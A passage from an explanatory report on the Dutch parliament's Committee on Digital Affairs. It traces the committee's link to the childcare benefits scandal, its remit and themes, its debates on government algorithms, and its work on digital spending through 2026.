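The House later set up another, broader inquiry into fraud policy and public services. Its report, "Blind voor mens en recht" ("Blind to people and the law"), dates from 26 February 2024, according to a correction published by the Tweede Kamer (2024). In written answers about the report, published by the Tweede Kamer, the inquiry's members said their recommendations connected with discussions and improvements already under way. They had not examined the years after their research period in depth, so their work is of limited use for judging how well those improvements worked.

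### The cabinet resigns

The whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, and Rutte sent the House a 26-page response to the inquiry the same day. The government's web page for the response, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (Rijksoverheid, 2021), also includes a decree that widened the compensation scheme and arranged for the tax authority to pay affected parents a fixed sum at short notice.

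Elections were already due in March, so the resignation was more symbolic than practical. The ministers stayed on as a caretaker government, which handles current business until its successor takes office and by convention avoids controversial new plans. This one stayed until January 2022 and remained responsible for compensating the parents.

The House debated the resignation and the inquiry's report together on 19 January. Geert Wilders, the leader of the PVV, directed his criticism at Rutte. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2021), another speaker countered that the inquiry had not blamed everything on one man, and that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem. That is a fair reading of the report, which criticises ministers from several parties as well as officials, judges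 and parliament.

### Did the scandal lead to the committee?

The House voted for the committee in October 2020, so the inquiry's report that December cannot have been the cause. The scandal itself could have been, because it was already public. The Ombudsman had written about CAF 11 in 2017. In late August 2019 the SP presented a "black book" on the affair, which received media attention. That November an independent advisory committee found that the tax authority had been institutionally biased against the CAF 11 parents, and in March 2020 further reports showed that the problems were much wider. The cabinet decided to compensate parents before "Update vereist" came out. Members who voted in October therefore knew about the scandal, if not its full extent.

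The committee's advocates did not use the scandal to make their case, which is the better argument against a causal link. "Update vereist", the Tweede Kamer report that recommended the committee, does not mention the scandal, although two of the organisations that knew most about it, the National Ombudsman and the Data Protection Authority, had taken part in the temporary committee's round tables. The report does cite the tax authority's online portal as an example of how the government communicates with citizens.

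The omission is more striking because the temporary committee did write about discrimination by algorithms. Its examples were recruitment software at Amazon that ranked women's applications at the bottom, American software that predicted drug crime mostly where the police had recorded it before, and the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law on SyRI did not strike the fair balance between fighting fraud and respecting private life that the European Convention on Human Rights requires, because the system's use was not transparent or verifiable enough. SyRI was separate from the tax authority's risk model. The ruling is evidence that members were worried about government algorithms by spring 2020, but not that the benefits scandal was the reason.

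Nobody raised the scandal in the debate of 30 September 2020 either. By then the Data Protection Authority had published its conclusions about nationality, which would have been a strong argument for the committee. Sienot of D66 asked which data and algorithms lay behind the decisions people hand over to machines, but he did not mention the benefits department. Bosma listed a series of government IT problems, including the "drama" at the employee insurance agency UWV, but did not bring up the tax authority. Van Dam, a member of the temporary committee, was in the chamber that evening, according to the Tweede Kamer record. He was already working on the benefits inquiry, but he did not speak.

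Neither the motion that the House adopted the following week nor the remit letter that Leijten signed as chair in June 2021 mentions the scandal. This is weaker evidence than the temporary committee's report and the debate provide, because documents like the motion and the letter usually cite earlier decisions and leave out motives. Leijten's letter, published by the Tweede Kamer, traces the committee's formal history through a series of parliamentary papers. The report and the debate were meant to persuade other members, so the people making the case had every reason to use their best examples.

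A likely explanation is that in 2020 the House saw the scandal as a matter of benefits, fraud policy and the courts, and not yet as a digital subject. The inquiry's assignment left out risk profiles based on nationality, and in December Van Dam asked the Speaker to pass the report on to the Finance committee. With hindsight, this looks like the habit of sorting subjects by ministry that "Update vereist" criticises. The inquiry's members listed the division of responsibilities among several ministries as one explanation for the long delay in helping parents. The two reports fit together, but neither the temporary committee nor the inquiry made the connection.

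The case for a link rests largely on the people involved. Van Dam served on the temporary committee and then chaired the benefits inquiry. However, he was already helping to design the inquiry into digitalisation in June 2019, about a year before the benefits inquiry began, so his interest in digital policy did not come from it. Leijten went from the benefits inquiry to chairing the new committee. She had not been on the temporary committee and did not sign the October motion, so her background cannot explain why the House created the new committee, though it may have influenced what the committee did.

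The later vote to guarantee the committee a place in the Rules of Procedure took place after the cabinet had fallen, so the scandal could have affected it. It might explain why the PVV now voted in favour, but there is no evidence of this, and nearly every other party had already supported the committee.

The new committee's interest in algorithms is also hard to attribute to the scandal, which gave the House a painful Dutch example of a concern it already had. Leijten's letter lists algorithmic decision-making among its subjects, but Middendorp had written a policy paper on human control over algorithms in 2019, in which he asked the cabinet to look for gaps in their supervision. The cabinet replied that a separate regulator was unnecessary. The temporary committee returned to the question a year later and warned that discrimination by algorithms might fall outside the remit of every existing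 regulator.

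## The committee's remit, its first agenda and how the design has held up

The Dutch voted from 15 to 17 March 2021, and the new House first met on 31 March. The revised Rules of Procedure took effect that day, so the Committee on Digital Affairs formally existed before it had any members. The rules (Tweede Kamer, 2021) list it with European Affairs and Kingdom Relations as one of three standing committees in addition to those for the ministries. The first members joined on 6 April, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden* (2021). At that day's sitting, the chair thanked the temporary committee and proposed discharging it.

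The new committee had 35 members and 31 substitutes, according to Computable, and the members came from all seventeen parties in the House. Only Azarkan and Van Weerdenburg had also sat on the temporary committee. Bosma, the only outright critic of the plan in 2020, became a substitute member a week later, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden* (2021) for 13 April. Leijten of the SP was the committee's acting chair.

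### Two months without a remit

The committee held its first procedural meeting on 12 May. It asked eight members, each from a different party, to propose what it should cover, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van woensdag 12 mei 2021* (2021). Until the group reported, the committee put off seven offers and invitations, including some from the Data Protection Authority, the public prosecution service and the Rathenau Institute.

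They also put off the cabinet's offer of briefings on any digital subject that interested them. Ollongren, Knops and colleagues (2021) had made the offer on 11 May in a letter congratulating the new members. Five members of government from three ministries signed it on behalf of what they called the coordinating departments. Verhoeven had argued for a single minister because there were too many coordinators, a problem the committee encountered in its first week of work.

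On 12 May, without waiting for the remit, members took over the lead from Economic Affairs on two proposed EU laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which deals with the power of the largest technology companies. Because a caretaker government was in office, they also had to decide whether these subjects were too controversial to handle before the next cabinet took office. They decided the subjects were not too controversial, gave themselves six days to submit questions and asked the cabinet to reply a week after that.

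On 27 May the committee took over two letters about an incident with the Google and Apple software behind CoronaMelder, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van donderdag 27 mei 2021* (2021). The Health committee had offered the letters and stayed on as a following committee. This was close to the model Buitenweg had described in 2020, with CoronaMelder as her example. But Digital Affairs then set the letters aside until it had a remit, so the transfer initially delayed scrutiny instead of improving it. The delay probably did little harm, because the Health committee had already added the letters to a plenary debate on the coronavirus.

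### Five tasks and six themes

The members adopted their remit on 9 June and explained it in the letter to the other committees' chairs, published by the Tweede Kamer. They kept the five tasks that the temporary committee had proposed but changed the order. Scrutiny of the responsible minister dropped from first place to third, and taking the lead on digital questions that cross committee boundaries moved from fourth to first. This may be partly because there was still no minister for digitalisation. The members wrote that, without one, they would scrutinise whichever member of government they mainly dealt with.

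A committee that starts from a subject instead of a ministry has to describe that subject. The members did so in six themes.

| Theme | Examples in the remit |
|---|---|
| Emerging and future technologies | Artificial intelligence and the proposed EU regulation on it, blockchain, speech recognition, quantum technology |
| Digital citizenship and democracy | Disinformation, the role of social media, new forms of public participation |
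| Digital fundamental rights and data ethics | Algorithmic decision-making, protection of personal data, supervision |
| Digital infrastructure and economy | 5G and 6G, data centres, online platforms, the market power of large technology companies |
| Online safety and cybersecurity | Encryption, data leaks, online identity |
| Digitalising government | Digital public services, data collection by government, government IT projects |

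The six themes overlap on algorithms. A system like the tax authority's risk model would fit the third theme as algorithmic decision-making, the sixth as government use of data, and possibly the first as artificial intelligence. This overlap is harmless because one committee handles all six.

The boundary with other committees is harder to draw. Subjects that belong to a single policy field, such as digital teaching materials, the electronic exchange of patient data and big data in farming, were to stay with their existing committees. The members suggested that those committees could name Digital Affairs as a following committee, and offered to help if asked. But the third theme also includes ethical rules for the use of technology in healthcare and in the classroom. If the government proposed software that predicts which pupils will fall behind, both Education and Digital Affairs could claim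 the proposal under the remit.

### How a subject changes hands

Suppose the Finance committee receives a letter about an algorithm that selects benefit applications for checking. Under the procedure in the remit letter, its members would first include the new letter in an overview of all their papers with a digital element, then decide at a procedure meeting whether to offer it to Digital Affairs. If they offer it, the members of Digital Affairs would put it on their agenda and check it against their remit. They would probably take the lead, since algorithmic decision-making is one of their subjects. They could then send written questions or hold a debate, and Finance would stay involved as a following committee.

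This only works if both committees agree. The Finance members could decide that the letter was mainly about benefits and keep it. The members of Digital Affairs wrote that, in cases the remit does not settle, the committees would work out together which of them was most involved, and that one would take the lead. They did not say who would decide if the committees could not agree, a question Bosma had raised in 2020.

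The proposed EU regulation on artificial intelligence caused no such trouble. The European Commission published it on 21 April 2021, and on 27 May the committee took the lead on it but waited for the Dutch government's assessment. The minister of Foreign Affairs sent that on 31 May, along with an assessment of the Commission's wider AI policy. For the meeting of 9 June, staff proposed handling the papers together, with written questions to the cabinet and a conversation with Vestager, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Procedurevergadering (via videoverbinding)* (2021). The committees for Home Affairs, Justice, Economic Affairs and European Affairs followed the matter.

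This was a clear improvement on October 2019, when three committees each received one of the cabinet's letters on AI. The temporary committee had wanted the House to get involved in EU legislation early, but the deadline for questions was 10 September, more than four months after the Commission's proposal and after a two-month summer recess.

Other transfers had barely begun by the summer. Finance, Government Expenditure, Agriculture and Defence had replied to the remit letter by 7 July, but the committee postponed all four replies until its next meeting, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van woensdag 7 juli 2021* (2021). That meeting was in September.

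Defence had also made the simpler request that Digital Affairs appoint a rapporteur, a member who follows one subject closely on a committee's behalf, for the armed forces' IT project GrIT. Van Weerdenburg got the job. Digital Affairs could share its expertise in this way without an argument about who owned the project. It was the kind of help-desk work that Bosma, a member of Van Weerdenburg's party, had mocked.

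### The first agenda

On 23 June the committee chose six subjects for its first knowledge agenda, listed in the Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van woensdag 23 juni 2021* (2021):

- artificial intelligence
- government investment in IT
- digital resilience
- protection of personal data
- the use of algorithms
- the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act

The members adopted the agenda on 7 July and decided to publish the subjects and research questions on the House's website. At the same meeting, they agreed to hold six debates with the government, one for each theme of the remit, as proposed in the Tweede Kamer's *Procedurevergadering (via videoverbinding)* (2021) for that day. They would add documents to the relevant debate. The first document, a letter from Knops about government websites that did not follow basic security rules, went to the debate on digitalising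 government.

Grouping papers by theme made it easier to discuss related subjects together, but a paper could wait a long time for its debate. As of July, none of the six debates had a date. The programme up to Christmas consisted of procedure meetings, briefings, introductory talks and round tables, with guests such as the Court of Audit, the National Ombudsman, municipalities and regulators. Many of these guests had already spoken to the temporary committee. This was a reasonable way to spend the autumn, because the new members needed to learn the subject and the ministers were due to leave office. But the committee had gathered a good deal of advice before it scheduled any debate with a minister.

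Individual members could act faster. Leijten read in a newspaper on 21 June that the European privacy watchdog wanted to ban facial recognition in public spaces. Two days later, the committee backed her request for a cabinet response and asked the minister for Legal Protection to provide it.

### One state secretary, several ministers

Alexandra van Huffelen, previously responsible for benefits, became state secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation on 10 January 2022. Computable reported that the committee elected a new chair, Roelien Kamminga of the VVD, and that Leijten stayed on as a member.

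The committee's designers had wanted it to have a main counterpart in the cabinet, and now it had one. But responsibility was still divided. On 8 March, Van Huffelen set out the new cabinet's digital policy in a joint letter to the committee with the ministers of Economic Affairs, Justice and Security, and Legal Protection (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2022). This was still better than ministers writing separately to several committees.

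On 22 March Van Huffelen debated digital government, data use, algorithms and digital identity with the committee. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022) lists eleven letters on the agenda. All dated from before Van Huffelen took office, and the oldest was thirteen months old. Each member had four minutes to speak. Van Weerdenburg called it a happy day, because the temporary committee had pressed for a member of government with this portfolio, but would have preferred a full minister with no other duties. Van Weerdenburg said nobody could cover all the papers in the time allowed, and concentrated on the government's 128-page IT strategy, which had many illustrations but no timetable.

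Algorithms took up much of the debate:

- **Supervision:** Rajkowski (VVD) noted that the Data Protection Authority was to become the watchdog for algorithms and asked for more formal cooperation with the regulators of individual sectors.
- **Discrimination:** Van Baarle (DENK) wanted a legal duty to build safeguards against discrimination into systems from the start. Rajkowski was not sure that this would add anything to the existing ban on discrimination.
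- **Transparency:** Bouchallikh (GroenLinks) called for a national register showing which algorithms public bodies use, and for a binding human rights assessment.

Bouchallikh supported the last demand with Amnesty International's report on the human rights violations in the benefits scandal. Van Baarle said that discriminatory algorithms had destroyed people. Nobody had made this connection to the scandal in the debate of September 2020. Two of the letters on the agenda also dealt with motions that the House had filed with its papers on the benefits inquiry. Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks had proposed the motion on the algorithm register, and Lilian Marijnissen of the SP had proposed the one on cleaning up contaminated data in government systems.

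The *Planningsoverzicht voor vaste commissie Digitale Zaken 2022* (2022) shows that the government planned to send letters in spring 2022 on the algorithm watchdog, the register, internal oversight of algorithms and the human rights assessment. In December 2021 the committee had put one document on hold until the cabinet responded to Amnesty's recommendations. The document eventually went to a debate on government algorithms and data ethics planned for 29 September 2022, according to a decision list from the Tweede Kamer (2022).

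Not all of the committee's members attended its meetings. Eight came on 22 March, and four, including Kamminga, came to a debate on information management and IT projects later that spring (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Low attendance is normal when parties send one spokesperson each, but it meant that the daily work depended on a small group, as it had before 2021.

Debates elsewhere in the House also continued to leave out the digital side of digital subjects. In the Tweede Kamer's *Hoofdlijnendebat Digitale zaken* (2022), held on 30 June, Van Weerdenburg said that a debate on data centres the week before had mostly concerned electricity and land use, and that nobody on the government's side had discussed whether the country needed data centres for its digital future. Data centres are explicitly part of the committee's remit. Van Weerdenburg's complaint was similar to the temporary committee's in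 2020, although here the missing spokespeople were in the cabinet.

### From law to code

Three years later, the committee's two rapporteurs on the "digital rule of law" examined a gap that affects every committee. Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint group of the greens and Labour, and Jesse Six Dijkstra of the centrist NSC asked researchers for three factsheets on how the government uses IT systems to carry out laws. They discussed the factsheets with the researchers at a briefing in February 2025.

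Laws often contain compromises, vague terms and room for judgement, while a computer needs exact rules such as "if this, then that". Somebody has to decide, for instance, what counts as a household or a sufficient reason. *Digitale rechtsstaat* (Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, 2025) explained that the developers of IT systems, some of whom work for private companies, often make these choices. They frequently fail to record or justify their choices properly, so parliament cannot judge or change them. The rapporteurs concluded that the House has too little insight into how laws are translated into code.

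Their remedy is the "Digitale toets" ("Digital test"), ten questions that members can ask about a bill. It is meant for bills that require the government to decide on the rights or duties of a large group of people, and for fields such as tax and social security, where automated decisions are already common. Members can ask, among other things:

- whether anyone has translated the bill into decision rules and tested the resulting code;
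- whether outsiders can trace how the organisation applying the law has interpreted its open terms;
- whether the data are good enough, particularly if they come from another part of government;
- whether people can still contact the government in a way that is not digital;
- whether officials can correct mistakes or set the system aside to deal with an individual case.

That last question would have been useful in 2004, when the cabinet rejected a hardship clause for childcare benefit. The test would have helped less with the all-or-nothing rule, because the tax authority adopted it years after the law had passed. To notice that rule, members would have needed to follow how officials applied the law. The test's final question, on when and how the government will evaluate a law's digital implementation, partly addresses this need.

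On 2 July 2025 the committee decided to publish the report and the test, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken* (2025). The rapporteurs assessed the House as a whole, not the committee itself, and their finding shows how much of the original problem remained after four years. The test is a good example of the support for other committees that the temporary committee had in mind, though it consists of sample questions that members are free to ignore.

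### The annual accounts

The committee's yearly meeting on the ministries' accounts is another test of the design, because it requires several ministers to answer for one subject. On 30 June 2025, members of government from Economic Affairs and Home Affairs attended, while the committee dealt with Justice and Security in writing. Kathmann complained that IT spending was scattered across countless departments and that nobody examined it as a whole, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2025). Kathmann pointed out that even at this meeting, members had the papers of only two ministries. Successive state secretaries had lacked the authority to make their colleagues act, so GroenLinks-PvdA wanted a minister for digital affairs with an investment budget.

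Six Dijkstra raised the issue of the algorithm register, which now existed but was far from complete. The House had asked every ministry for a plan to register its algorithms, and at least ten had not sent one, including Home Affairs, whose state secretary coordinated digital policy. The committee could keep asking about the register, but the ministries had to fill it, and they mostly answered to other committees.

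Kathmann, by then its longest-serving member, was much more positive about the committee itself, and praised coalition and opposition parties for working together to get digital subjects onto the political agenda. Kathmann is not a neutral judge, but had watched the committee from the start.

A year later, on 18 June 2026, the committee questioned representatives of all three ministries, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2026): Aerdts, state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty; Van der Burg, state secretary for Kingdom relations and government effectiveness; and Van Weel, the minister of Justice and Security. Committee members could now discuss the digital parts of the three ministries' accounts in one sitting, the kind of joint treatment the temporary committee had wanted.

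Digital spending was still hard to trace. Kathmann, now sitting for the party PRO, said nobody had firmly established what the government spends on IT, though people in and around government usually put it at €5 billion to €6 billion a year. Estimates for carrying out the national digitalisation strategy ranged from €800 million to €1 billion, but Aerdts, who coordinated the policy, had no budget for it. Van den Berg of the right-wing party JA21 asked what it would cost to replace American suppliers such as Microsoft and who would pay. El Boujdaini of D66 pointed out that almost the whole House voted for motions demanding change. Kathmann agreed, but said the cabinet was not funding what the House had asked for. She announced a motion asking the cabinet to find the money in the September budget or state which digital plans it would scale back or drop.
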